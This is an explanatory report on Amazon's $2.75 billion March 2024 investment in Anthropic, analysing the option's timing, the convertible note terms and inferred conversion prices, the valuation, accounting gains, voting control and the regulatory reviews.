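# Amazon's $2.75 billion second investment in Anthropic, March 2024

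## What did Amazon do on 27 March 2024, and why then?

On 27 March 2024 Amazon invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. Amazon had invested a first tranche, or instalment, of $1.25 billion in September 2023. This second tranche brought its total to $4 billion, the maximum the two companies had announced at the outset. The further $4 billion that Amazon announced in November 2024 is a separate investment.

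Anthropic is based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before founding the company with five others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its status as a public benefit corporation requires it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Amazon deals with Anthropic mostly through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, which rents computing power, storage and software to other companies. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so Anthropic was a valuable customer for AWS as well as a possible investment.

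In both tranches Amazon bought convertible notes, which are loans to a company that can turn into its shares on agreed terms. Amazon's notes can convert only into non-voting shares, and only "in certain circumstances", according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the decision in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into the deal.

### The agreement of September 2023

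Amazon and Anthropic announced an agreement on 25 September 2023 that combined an investment with commercial terms. Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, with $1.25 billion immediately and up to $2.75 billion later in a second note.

Amazon and Anthropic announced that AWS would be Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic would train its future models on Trainium, Amazon's alternative to Nvidia's processors, and run them on Inferentia, another chip Amazon designed. The trade site Gilbane, summarizing the press release, also reported that Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS. Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models from several developers. AWS customers would get early access to some features for adapting the models to their own data, and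 Amazon's engineers could build Claude into Amazon's products.

Amazon later noted that Claude had been on Bedrock since April 2023, five months before Amazon announced any investment in Anthropic. So Amazon did not need to invest to get Claude onto its platform. The deal added Anthropic's promise about future models and its agreement to use Amazon's chips. In September 2023, Amazon quoted its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting the collaboration to help customers get more value from Bedrock and the Trainium chip.

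The Competition and Markets Authority found that the commercial terms, which covered cloud supply, Bedrock access and a licence for Amazon's own use of Claude, were all non-exclusive. Anthropic could buy computing elsewhere and sell Claude through Amazon's competitors, and it did both. It could also accept investment from those competitors. On the day Amazon announced its first investment, Confino (2023) reported in *What is Anthropic?* that Google had already invested $300 million.

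### An option, with an expiry date

Many press accounts from March 2024 describe the second payment as fulfilling a promise. PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Investment in AI Firm Anthropic to $4 Billion*, for instance, says the money "completes the commitment the company promised" in September. If Amazon had already bound itself to pay, the only decision left to explain is the date.

Amazon's *10-K Annual Report* (2024), which covers the 2023 financial year, suggests instead that Amazon had a right to make the second investment rather than a duty. After recording the first note, Amazon disclosed in one sentence that it had an agreement to invest up to $2.75 billion more through another convertible note, and that the agreement "expires in Q1 2024". The amount is a maximum, so on its face Amazon could have bought a smaller note or none. The agreement also lapses at the end of the quarter, as an unused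 right normally would.

The sentence alone doesn't settle whether Amazon was obliged to invest, because "an agreement to invest" could describe an obligation, and banks' binding commitments to lend also expire. But the better-informed reports agree that Amazon had a choice. Day and Metz (2024), in the Bloomberg report *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, wrote that Amazon "had the right" to add the money as a convertible note before the end of March. According to Trusted Insight's *The latest investment brings Amazon’s total stake in the San Francisco company*, a summary of the New York Times report, Amazon said in September 2023 that it had "the option" to go to $4 billion.

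"Option" is therefore the accurate word, and Amazon could almost certainly have declined. It would then have kept its $1.25 billion note and given up the chance to buy the second note on the agreed terms. It is harder to tell whether declining would also have weakened Amazon's commercial position. The CMA removed parts of its description of the notes and the Bedrock arrangement at the companies' request, so the second payment could have been linked to the cloud terms, though nothing in the public text indicates that it was. The September agreement did commit Anthropic to keep supplying models to Bedrock.

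The exact day of expiry is also slightly uncertain, because Amazon gave only the quarter in its annual report. Journalists took this to mean the end of March, the latest date it allows.

### The announcement

Amazon announced the second tranche in a post on its corporate website. The post is mostly about products, and covers Claude's place on Bedrock, a new partnership with the consultancy Accenture to sell AI to regulated industries, and 32 named organisations already building on Claude through Bedrock, including Pfizer, Delta Air Lines and Siemens. In the last paragraph, Amazon repeated its plan to invest up to $4 billion "for a minority ownership position" and said it had made the additional $2.75 billion investment that day. The post does not mention an option or a deadline.

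Amazon quoted only one executive, Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president of data and AI. He praised Anthropic's work, especially the newly released Claude 3 models, and called generative AI "poised to be the most transformational technology of our time". He did not say why Amazon was paying in March.

Amazon took no seat on Anthropic's board, according to Storyfa's *Amazon makes $2.7 billion investment in startup Anthropic*, which appears to be a repost of CNBC's report. Amazon therefore had less formal influence at Anthropic than at Rivian, the electric vehicle maker, where an Amazon employee was a director. Press accounts put Anthropic's valuation at $18.4 billion.

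Storyfa called the deal the largest outside investment in Amazon's 30-year history, and Chain Store Age's *Amazon completes $4 billion investment in generative AI developer* called it Amazon's largest venture capital investment. Amazon's own post did not call it a record, but the claim is true if "outside investment" means buying a stake in a company without taking it over. The previous largest was Amazon's investment in Rivian, which cost over $1.3 billion. The first Anthropic tranche was just short of that amount, and the second was roughly double it.

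The $2.75 billion second tranche was unusually large for a minority stake without voting rights, though Amazon has spent more on buying whole companies. According to its *10-K Annual Report*, Amazon paid about $6.1 billion in cash for the film studio MGM in 2022 and also repaid $2.5 billion of MGM's debt. In 2023 it bought One Medical, a chain of clinics, for about $3.5 billion.

### Claude 3 or the deadline?

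Two events in March 2024 could explain the date. Anthropic released Claude 3, a much stronger set of models, and Amazon's option expired.

- **4 March:** Anthropic launched Claude 3 in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest, Sonnet the middle one and Opus the most capable. Sonnet became available on Bedrock the same day.
- **13 March:** Haiku arrived on Bedrock.
- **27 March, a Wednesday:** Amazon announced the second tranche.
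- **31 March, a Sunday:** the first quarter ended, and with it the last possible day of the option.
- **16 April:** Opus arrived on Bedrock.

At the launch Anthropic claimed that Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on most of the standard benchmarks. This was a significant claim in March 2024 because GPT-4 had been the leading model for a year. Amazon repeated the comparison with GPT-4 in its announcement, citing reasoning, mathematics and coding, almost three weeks before its own Bedrock customers could use Opus. The press made the comparison too. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon invests $2.75B more in OpenAI competitor Anthropic* (2024) opens by introducing Anthropic as a startup whose model can outperform GPT-4 in several kinds of task.

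Claude 3 launched 23 days before the investment and may have persuaded Amazon to make it, but Amazon's mention of the model in its announcement doesn't show that it did. A company announcing a $2.75 billion investment will mention its partner's best recent product whether or not that product influenced the decision.

The 23 days between Claude 3's launch and the investment also don't show how long Amazon had to judge the models. Sonnet was on Bedrock on launch day, so AWS staff must have been working with at least one of the models beforehand, and Amazon may have formed its view of Claude 3 in February or earlier.

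The deadline explains the date much better. Amazon paid 184 days after the announcement on 25 September, and the option lasted at most 188 days. A day picked at random from that period would have had an under 3% chance of falling in the last five days. This calculation is crude, since nobody picks such dates at random, but it shows how close the payment was to the expiry. At the time, CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024) gave the expiry date from Amazon's filing and noted that the quarter "ends this week".

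A sensible holder of an option would likely also wait that long, because until the option expires it can keep its cash and watch how the company develops. There can be reasons to pay sooner, such as the company urgently needing the money or the terms getting worse with time, but no public account mentions one here. Amazon would probably have paid in late March whether it had always meant to invest the full $4 billion or was undecided until it saw Claude 3.

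The deadline required Amazon to decide before April, so we can't infer from the date why it chose to invest or whether it would have done so without Claude 3.

Indirect evidence mostly suggests that Amazon was likely to pay anyway. It had publicly attached a $4 billion figure to the partnership in September 2023, and stopping at $1.25 billion would have looked like a loss of confidence in its most important AI partner. Google had agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic, so if Amazon held back, a cloud competitor might become the larger backer. Anthropic also used AWS and Trainium, which gave Amazon a reason to want the company well funded regardless of how one generation of models turned out.

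Amazon also went ahead under regulatory scrutiny. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Amazon could have cited the open inquiry as a reason to let its option to invest lapse. Its decision to invest is consistent with having largely made up its mind already, but equally consistent with having just been impressed by Claude 3.

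If the Claude 3 models had clearly trailed GPT-4, the outcome might still have been different, because Amazon would have had a reason to buy a smaller note or seek better terms, and the option gave it room to try. At most, it seems defensible to say that Claude 3 removed a possible reason for Amazon to decline.

Better evidence of Amazon's reasons probably exists. The FTC's orders asked for the strategic rationale behind each investment, and the companies supplied information until September 2024. An internal approval dated before Amazon had tested Claude 3 would be strong evidence that the models were not the deciding reason, while a memo making the payment depend on those tests would strongly suggest that they were. But the FTC anonymised or redacted the companies' internal documents in its staff report on the inquiry, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025),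 to protect commercial secrets. Amazon's reasons for exercising the option are therefore known only from what it chose to publish that day.

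## How was the investment structured, and what price did Amazon pay?

Amazon received no Anthropic shares for its $2.75 billion in March 2024. It received a second convertible note, and the number of shares that note could become depended on its conversion price, the amount of principal (the sum lent) exchanged for each share:

shares received = principal ÷ conversion price

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into stock at a fixed price of $2 a share. The investor knows from the start that the note can become 50 shares, however valuable the company later becomes. If the shares are worth $10 each at conversion, the investor gets $500 of stock. If they are worth only $1, the investor would rather have the $100 back.

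The conversion price is therefore the real price of the deal, and it stayed secret for more than two years. In June 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) still described the notes as having "undisclosed conversion terms".

Conversion usually depends on some event, which in Anthropic's case was often a new funding round. Business Insider's *Amazon's $8 billion Anthropic investment balloons to $61 billion* explains that the debt turns into equity as the company raises more money. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the notes became nonvoting preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails. Since the listing, they convert into Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry the same rights as the publicly traded Class A shares except on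 voting and conversion, and they generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The lack of a vote therefore reduces Amazon's influence but probably has very little effect on the shares' resale value.

### Why lend money instead of buying shares?

The note gave Amazon some protection that shares would not have, without reducing its potential gain. Lenders rank ahead of shareholders when a company fails, and can demand repayment when the loan matures. This protection was limited, because an AI company that has failed after spending its money on computing may have little left to repay anyone.

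The terms at the 2026 listing protected Amazon even more. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that the notes Amazon kept after the listing convert at the lowest of the original conversion price, the offering price and a ten-day average. Amazon would therefore get more shares if Anthropic's stock fell below the original conversion price. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that never convert. Amazon may not have had all of these terms in 2024.

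A note brought Anthropic billions of dollars without immediately creating a large new shareholder. It also made a deal easier to agree while the company's value was changing quickly. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private company shares, lists a valuation of $4.55 billion in May 2023 and $14.55 billion that October. Amazon and Anthropic signed their agreement between those dates, in September, when any valuation would have been easy to dispute. With a note, the parties can postpone the question by taking the conversion price from a later funding round, or they can settle the price in private. Notes also allowed the ownership cap to limit how much Amazon could convert at a time.

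Anthropic records Amazon's notes as a liability at fair value (their estimated current market value), so it reports a loss on them whenever the company becomes more valuable. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts that loss at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The figure covers all of Amazon's outstanding notes, including those from the later $4 billion investment. It is an accounting loss that cost Anthropic no cash.

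### Cash or cloud credits?

Amazon did not specify the form of payment in its announcement. Cloud companies sometimes pay for part of a stake in an AI developer with credits for computing time, which cost them less than face value. If Amazon did this, $2.75 billion overstates what it gave up.

Amazon much more likely paid in cash than in credits for its servers. The notes are debts with a dollar principal, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever doesn't convert. It would be odd for a company to accept credits for one supplier's servers and promise to repay their full face value in cash.

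Anthropic has also signed notes that explicitly did not involve cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a March 2026 agreement in which the chip company Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent for equipment. The contract bars cash payment of any amount drawn on a note. No public account of Amazon's notes mentions a similar clause. This is only indirect evidence that Amazon paid cash, and a payment record or the text of the March 2024 note would be stronger.

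Even if Amazon paid entirely in cash, some of the money will have come back to it because Anthropic was a large AWS customer. But Anthropic could choose when and how to spend cash, including on salaries and other companies' computing, which it could not do with AWS credits.

### The $18.4 billion valuation

The valuation in the press accounts of March 2024 comes from CNBC. Slashdot's *Amazon Spends $2.75 Billion on AI Startup Anthropic* quotes CNBC as reporting that Amazon invested at Anthropic's most recent valuation, $18.4 billion. CNBC cited a single unnamed source.

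The $18.4 billion valuation came from an earlier funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Forge Global lists it as post-money, meaning it is the value of the whole company including the money raised in that round. That money doesn't obviously include Amazon's second tranche.

It is tempting to work out Amazon's stake from this number. Dividing $2.75 billion by $18.4 billion gives about 15%, and dividing the full $4 billion by $18.4 billion gives about 22%. Neither was Amazon's stake, for several reasons:

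- Amazon held notes, so on 27 March 2024 the second tranche gave it no shares at all.
- The sums assume that the notes convert at the $18.4 billion valuation, which only CNBC's source supports.
- New money makes the company bigger. If Amazon had bought $2.75 billion of new shares at a valuation of $18.4 billion, the company would have been worth $21.15 billion afterwards and Amazon would have owned 13% of it.
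- Later funding rounds created more shares, which shrank everyone's percentage.

It is also unclear which shares the $18.4 billion valuation includes. Forge Global lists the same price, $30.00 a share, for Google's October 2023 purchase at a $14.55 billion valuation and for shares sold at the $18.4 billion valuation. If the price didn't change, the valuation rose by $3.85 billion only because it included about 128 million more shares. Some of these could be shares set aside for Amazon's notes, in which case adding Amazon's money to the valuation would count part of it twice. The share price is therefore a more reliable basis for comparison than the valuation.

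### The conversion prices disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's October 2026 filing included financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google as exhibits, but Rijo notes that several conversion prices were blacked out. Anthropic disclosed fuller terms in an amendment on 17 November. From these, Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports two conversion prices for the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024, roughly $2.09 and $5.05 a share, "depending on the year".

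The two conversion prices can't be compared directly with share prices from 2024, because Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors gives the example of shares sold in the spring of 2026 at $589.01, which became $58.90 after the split. Multiplied by ten to undo the split, the conversion prices are roughly $20.90 and $50.50. Forge Global lists classes of preferred stock at nearly the same prices, $20.93 and $50.48.

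The totals in the final prospectus show that the March 2024 note almost certainly converts at $2.09, even though the most natural reading of "depending on the year" is that only the 2023 note converts at that price and everything Amazon paid in 2024 converts at $5.05.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the notes outstanding just before the listing had $6.2 billion of principal and could convert into 1,840,444,962 shares. If only the first tranche had the lower conversion price of $2.09, at most $1.25 billion of principal could convert at that price, and at least $4.95 billion would convert at $5.05. That would produce about 1.58 billion shares, roughly 260 million fewer than the reported total, so at least part of the March 2024 note must convert at the lower price.

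The same totals also show how the principal divides between the two prices. Call the principal at the lower price L and the principal at the higher price H, both in billions of dollars:

L + H = 6.2

L ÷ 2.09 + H ÷ 5.05 = 1.84

The solution is about $2.2 billion at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05. The $6.2 billion is rounded, but this changes the $4.0 billion by only about $0.1 billion either way.

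Amazon's later investment, announced in November 2024, was also $4 billion. All of the later notes probably convert at $5.05, and the $2.2 billion is probably what remained of the first two tranches. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up: The Judgment Calls* cites an Amazon quarterly report that records $8.0 billion of notes bought from 2023 to 2025. With $6.2 billion outstanding before the listing, about $1.8 billion had already converted, which matches the difference between the original $4.0 billion and the remaining $2.2 billion.

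On this reading, "the year" means 2023, when Amazon made the agreement under which it paid the second tranche in 2024.

Forge Global's list of share classes also suggests that both tranches converted at $20.93. The classes priced at $20.93 add up to about $4.25 billion, and those at $50.48 to about $4.34 billion. If only the first tranche had converted at $20.93, the first total should be closer to $1.25 billion. Both totals are somewhat above $4 billion, perhaps because companies often authorise more shares than they issue. Forge Global doesn't say which investor holds each class. The $50.48 class first appears under Amazon's November 2024 deal, and its price is exactly 10% below the $56.09 that investors paid in March 2025, so it looks like a discount on a share price from well after the second tranche.

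The lower price for the March 2024 note is very likely right, but it is still an inference. The published totals don't divide the notes by date, and the calculation assumes that there are only two conversion prices and that interest doesn't convert into shares. Forge Global lists two other share classes under the November 2024 deal, at $53.28 and $56.09, but higher prices would mean fewer shares and so a larger shortfall for the rival reading. Interest would need to add about $1.3 billion of convertible debt to make up the shortfall, which is hard to reconcile with Cape Fear Advisors' description of the share count as fixed.

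### Did Amazon buy below the market price?

Other investors were paying considerably more than $20.93 a share in March 2024. The best evidence comes from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in Anthropic. FTX's estate was selling most of its Anthropic shares that month to about two dozen institutions for $884 million. According to a CoinDesk report carried by Binance (2024) two days before Amazon's payment, the largest buyer, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, which works out to $30.00 a share.

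The table compares this with the prices Forge Global lists, all before the ten-for-one split.

| Date | Transaction | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Series C funding round | $11.23 |
| October 2023 | Google's purchase | $30.00 |
| March 2024 | Series D shares, at the $18.4 billion valuation | $27.00 and $30.00 |
| March 2024 | FTX estate's sale to the Abu Dhabi buyer | $30.00 |
| March 2024 | Amazon's second note (inferred conversion price) | $20.93 |
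| March 2025 | Series E funding round | $56.09 |

Forge Global's entry for the $18.4 billion valuation does not mention Menlo Ventures, so the share price in Menlo's round is a slight inference. The entry lists Amazon as an investor, but its shares total only $270 million, so they can't be what Amazon received for its $2.75 billion.

Amazon's price of $20.93 a share was about 30% below $30.00. If $30.00 a share corresponds to a valuation of $18.4 billion, $20.93 corresponds to about $12.8 billion. CNBC's source was probably right that Anthropic's latest valuation was $18.4 billion but wrong that Amazon's deal used it.

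FTX was bankrupt and might have accepted a low price for its shares, which would make Amazon's discount larger than 30%. Amazon's note was also a loan with a claim to repayment, while the FTX buyers got only shares. The note should therefore have been worth more than the shares it could become, yet Amazon paid a lower price than the FTX buyers.

Amazon most likely got the discount in March 2024 because it had agreed on the price, or a formula that limited it, in September 2023. At that point the last funding round had been at $11.23 a share, so $20.93 would have been 86% higher. In October 2023, Google paid $30.00 a share.

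If so, the option was already worth about $1.2 billion on paper when Amazon exercised it. At $20.93 a share, $2.75 billion converts into about 131 million pre-split shares, which would have cost $3.9 billion at $30.00 each. Nearly any investor with the cash would have taken that offer, which makes Claude 3 less important as an explanation for the payment. The models would have had to disappoint badly enough to cut Anthropic's share price by about 30% before exercising the option stopped making sense on financial grounds alone.

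### What the second tranche was worth at the listing

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its stock market listing. The next table uses that price to value Amazon's $2.75 billion investment at three conversion prices, all adjusted for the split. The middle row shows what Amazon would have had if it had paid the same price as the FTX buyers.

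| Conversion price | Shares | Value at $83 | Multiple of the money invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.09 (inferred) | 1.32 billion | $109 billion | 40 |
| $3.00 (FTX sale) | 917 million | $76 billion | 28 |
| $5.05 | 545 million | $45 billion | 16 |

The 30% discount was worth about $1.2 billion in March 2024 and about $33 billion at the offering price. Two prices were disclosed, and using the wrong one would understate the tranche's value by $64 billion.

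Dividing the $6.2 billion of principal by the 1.84 billion shares gives an average of $3.37 a share, which Cape Fear Advisors also report. Applying that average to the second tranche would give a value of about $68 billion, but it blends old and new notes and probably isn't the price of any of them.

The $109 billion is what the whole tranche would be worth if Amazon had converted all of it and could sell the shares at $83 each. The calculation doesn't account for the ownership cap, which kept most of the remaining notes from converting at the listing, or for the dates on which Amazon converted the rest. Amazon also could not have sold 1.32 billion shares at once without pushing the price down, since Anthropic's public offering was only 980 million shares.

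## How exposed did Amazon become, and how much control did it gain?

The second tranche raised the amount Amazon could lose on Anthropic from $1.25 billion to $4 billion. Amazon could have absorbed a total loss without difficulty. On 31 March 2024, four days after the payment, it had $73.3 billion in cash, according to comparative figures in Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026. The full $4 billion was about 5% of that sum, which includes some restricted cash but leaves out the bonds and other securities Amazon could have sold.

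Amazon earned $10.4 billion after tax in the first quarter of 2024 and $65.9 billion over the following twelve months. Losing the $4 billion from both tranches would have erased about five weeks of profit at the first rate, or three weeks at the second. The $4 billion also equaled about 16 days of Amazon's spending on property and equipment, which totaled $93.1 billion over those same twelve months.

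Amazon says its maximum loss on investments like this one is generally their value on its books plus any funding it still has to provide. In March 2024 it had just used up its option and had announced no further commitment, so its maximum loss was roughly the value of the notes. This measure excludes the cloud business AWS would have lost if Anthropic had failed.

### How the gains reached Amazon's profits

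Amazon accounts for its Anthropic notes and its Anthropic shares differently, which explains some sudden jumps in its profits.

Amazon carries the notes at fair value and records changes in that value in a separate part of shareholders' equity, not in profit. When a note converts into nonvoting preferred stock, Amazon moves the accumulated gain on that note into profit. After that, it revalues the stock only when a new price appears, typically from a funding round, or when it judges that the stock has lost value, and it records those changes in profit.

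Suppose Amazon buys a note for $100 and the note's fair value rises to $500. Amazon's assets grow by $400, but its profit doesn't change. If the note then converts into shares, Amazon reports a $400 profit that quarter, even though nothing about Anthropic has changed and Amazon has received no cash. If new investors later pay 20% more for similar shares, Amazon reports another $100 of profit.

Part of the notes converted in early 2025, and Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $3.3 billion, about 15% of its pre-tax profit for the quarter. GeekWire noted that the conversion happened around the same time as Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round that March, and that Amazon then valued its whole stake at $13.8 billion.

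The gain in early 2026 was much larger, at $16.8 billion, or 42% of Amazon's pre-tax profit for the quarter. About $4.5 billion came from converting more notes and $12.3 billion from revaluing the preferred stock. Nolan reported that Amazon attributed the revaluation to Anthropic's February funding round and the conversion of notes.

The notes that converted in early 2026 had probably cost Amazon about $0.4 billion. The value of its Anthropic preferred stock rose by $17.2 billion over the quarter, from $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion. Revaluation accounted for $12.3 billion of that increase, and newly converted stock for the remaining $4.9 billion or so, of which $4.5 billion was gain. A small conversion can therefore produce a large profit, so the size of the profit is a poor measure of how much of the original loan has become shares.

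### From $4 billion to $18 billion

The notes agreed in November 2024 brought Amazon's total investment to $8 billion by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Amazon switched to buying nonvoting preferred stock directly, investing $5 billion and agreeing to make up to $20 billion more available over time.

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) says the April deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, and infers that Amazon got better terms than other recent investors. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. If the $380 billion includes the money raised, as such figures usually do, both deals valued the existing company at $350 billion. Amazon still got a good price, because by April other investors were offering to buy at valuations above $800 billion.

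Amazon invested a second $5 billion before the end of June, since Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) gives $10 billion for the second quarter. The April agreement gave Amazon the option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any such investment would reduce the $20 billion. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), $15 billion was left by Amazon's July report, so Amazon had probably used the full option.

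The table covers Amazon's whole holding. None of its figures is for the March 2024 tranche alone.

| Date | Total invested | Notes, carrying value | Preferred stock, carrying value | Total carrying value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $8 billion | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $8 billion | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $18 billion | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion | $238.7 billion |

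The total rose by $164.5 billion in the six months to September, and only $10 billion of that was new money.

The September total also mixes two ways of valuing the same company. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon valued its notes at about $79.44 for each share they could convert into, but its preferred stock at only $56.40 a share. Amazon updated the notes' value every quarter and could take the expected stock market listing into account, but it had to keep the preferred stock's value near $58.90, the share price in Anthropic's last funding round. The $92.5 billion was therefore probably too low by September.

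Estimating fair value also takes a lot of judgment when nobody trades the asset. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Some difference is normal, because a borrower's credit risk affects the value it puts on its debt, but neither company has explained a gap this large.

Amazon now has far more to lose on paper than it did in March 2024. If Anthropic had collapsed in September 2026, Amazon would have had to write off $238.7 billion. The cash it had paid out was still $18 billion, so most of the write-off would have been unrealized gains.

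### What did Amazon own at the listing?

Amazon held 1.94 billion shares after Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026, or 14.6% of the company. If all its remaining notes converted, it would hold about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6%. Both percentages come from the final prospectus, but Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that the underwriters had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Including those shares lowers the percentages to about 14.5% and about 23.4%.

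The two holdings differ because of the ownership cap. Notes can convert into shares only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, unless Amazon waives the limit. Cape Fear Advisors report that notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing, leaving notes for 1.55 billion unconverted. More can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

Amazon's 14.6% holding appears to exceed the 12% cap, but the contract probably measures the cap against more shares than those outstanding. Amazon's preferred stock alone became about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the shares outstanding after the offering, so a cap measured against outstanding shares would have prevented any notes from converting. Including employee stock options and other shares Anthropic may issue later in the count would allow some notes to convert.

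Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the listing, and has not publicly said why. It loses little by waiting while the shares trade well above the conversion prices, because the notes still convert into the same number of shares. Converting gradually also spreads the accounting gains over several quarters. The shares that converted at the listing cost Amazon less than $1.5 billion and were worth about $24 billion at the offering price, so they should add more than $20 billion to its pre-tax profit for the fourth quarter of 2026.

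### Who votes?

Amazon owns a large share of Anthropic but has almost no say in how the company is run. It took no board seat in 2024, and its shares carry votes only where the law requires them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust's class of stock has no claim on Anthropic's profits, so the trustees have no investment to protect when they choose directors.

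The seven founders control most other stockholder decisions. Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company they own. That share has 50.1% of the general vote, including the vote on the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Even if Anthropic gave Amazon's shares the same votes as ordinary shares, Amazon would share the remaining 49.9% with every other stockholder, so a 14.6% holding would bring it about 7% of the vote.

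The Trust's authority also has limits, but they don't help Amazon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The founders' special share didn't exist in March 2024, when Amazon lacked formal power because of the terms of its notes and because it had no seat on the board.

Amazon's nonvoting stock also limits what outsiders can learn about its relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus has sections on major holders and related parties, and the company chooses which investors to include based on voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this excludes Amazon, although it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers.

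### Influence without votes

Amazon's practical influence comes mostly from business that Anthropic would find hard to move elsewhere. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and many customers buy Claude through AWS.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus. Lichtenberg quotes its statement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list every conceivable danger in the risk section of a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon has abused its position. But Anthropic does describe specific ways in which it could:

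- **Computing power:** a cloud provider may put its own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".
- **Information:** providers can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help their own AI businesses.

The first of these became more pressing for Amazon in early 2026, when it bought $15 billion of stock in OpenAI and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more under certain conditions. If Amazon buys the full amount, it will have invested $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly three times the $18 billion it has put into Anthropic. When computing capacity is scarce, AWS may have to choose between two AI developers partly owned by Amazon.

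Amazon has also tied some of its funding to its role as a supplier. None of the $20 billion it promised in April 2026 was available at first. Anthropic can choose to take the money in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Rijo notes that Anthropic kept the capacity targets secret when it filed the contract. On the disclosed terms, Amazon cannot withhold available money just because it dislikes a decision by Anthropic's board. But if Amazon fell behind in building data centres, Anthropic could be short of computing power and cash at the same time.

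Amazon's position as a lender probably matters less now than it did in 2024. The $6.2 billion of notes outstanding before the listing was under 5% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so Anthropic could easily have repaid them all. In March 2024, Amazon's notes were far larger relative to Anthropic's size.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that Amazon can affect Anthropic without going through its board. Andy Jassy was among the technology executives who raised concerns about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report citing one unnamed source. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its latest models. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) goes further and describes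 a phone call from Jassy as the trigger for the order.

If that account is right, the call affected Anthropic's business more than most stockholder votes could. But it is weak evidence of how much control the investment gave Amazon, because the head of Amazon could have raised such concerns with the government without owning any part of Anthropic. The investment also gave Amazon a financial reason not to raise them.

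### What did regulators decide?

Neither the UK nor the US inquiry ended with a decision on whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic.

The UK's CMA can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other's policy, a low standard that a minority investor can meet without controlling the board. The deal must also be big enough. Under the rules in force in 2024, either the target had to have more than £70 million of annual UK turnover, or the deal had to give the two companies a combined share of at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.

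The CMA opened its formal investigation in August 2024 and closed it on 27 September. It found that the deal met neither size test, so it had no power to take the review further. It therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence, and it never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition. A similar deal today would almost certainly be large enough, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's worldwide revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

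Newsquawk says such deals have historically avoided formal merger review because the stock is nonvoting. That is plausible in the United States, where companies must notify the government before large purchases of voting shares but generally not of nonvoting ones. The UK inquiry ended for a different reason.

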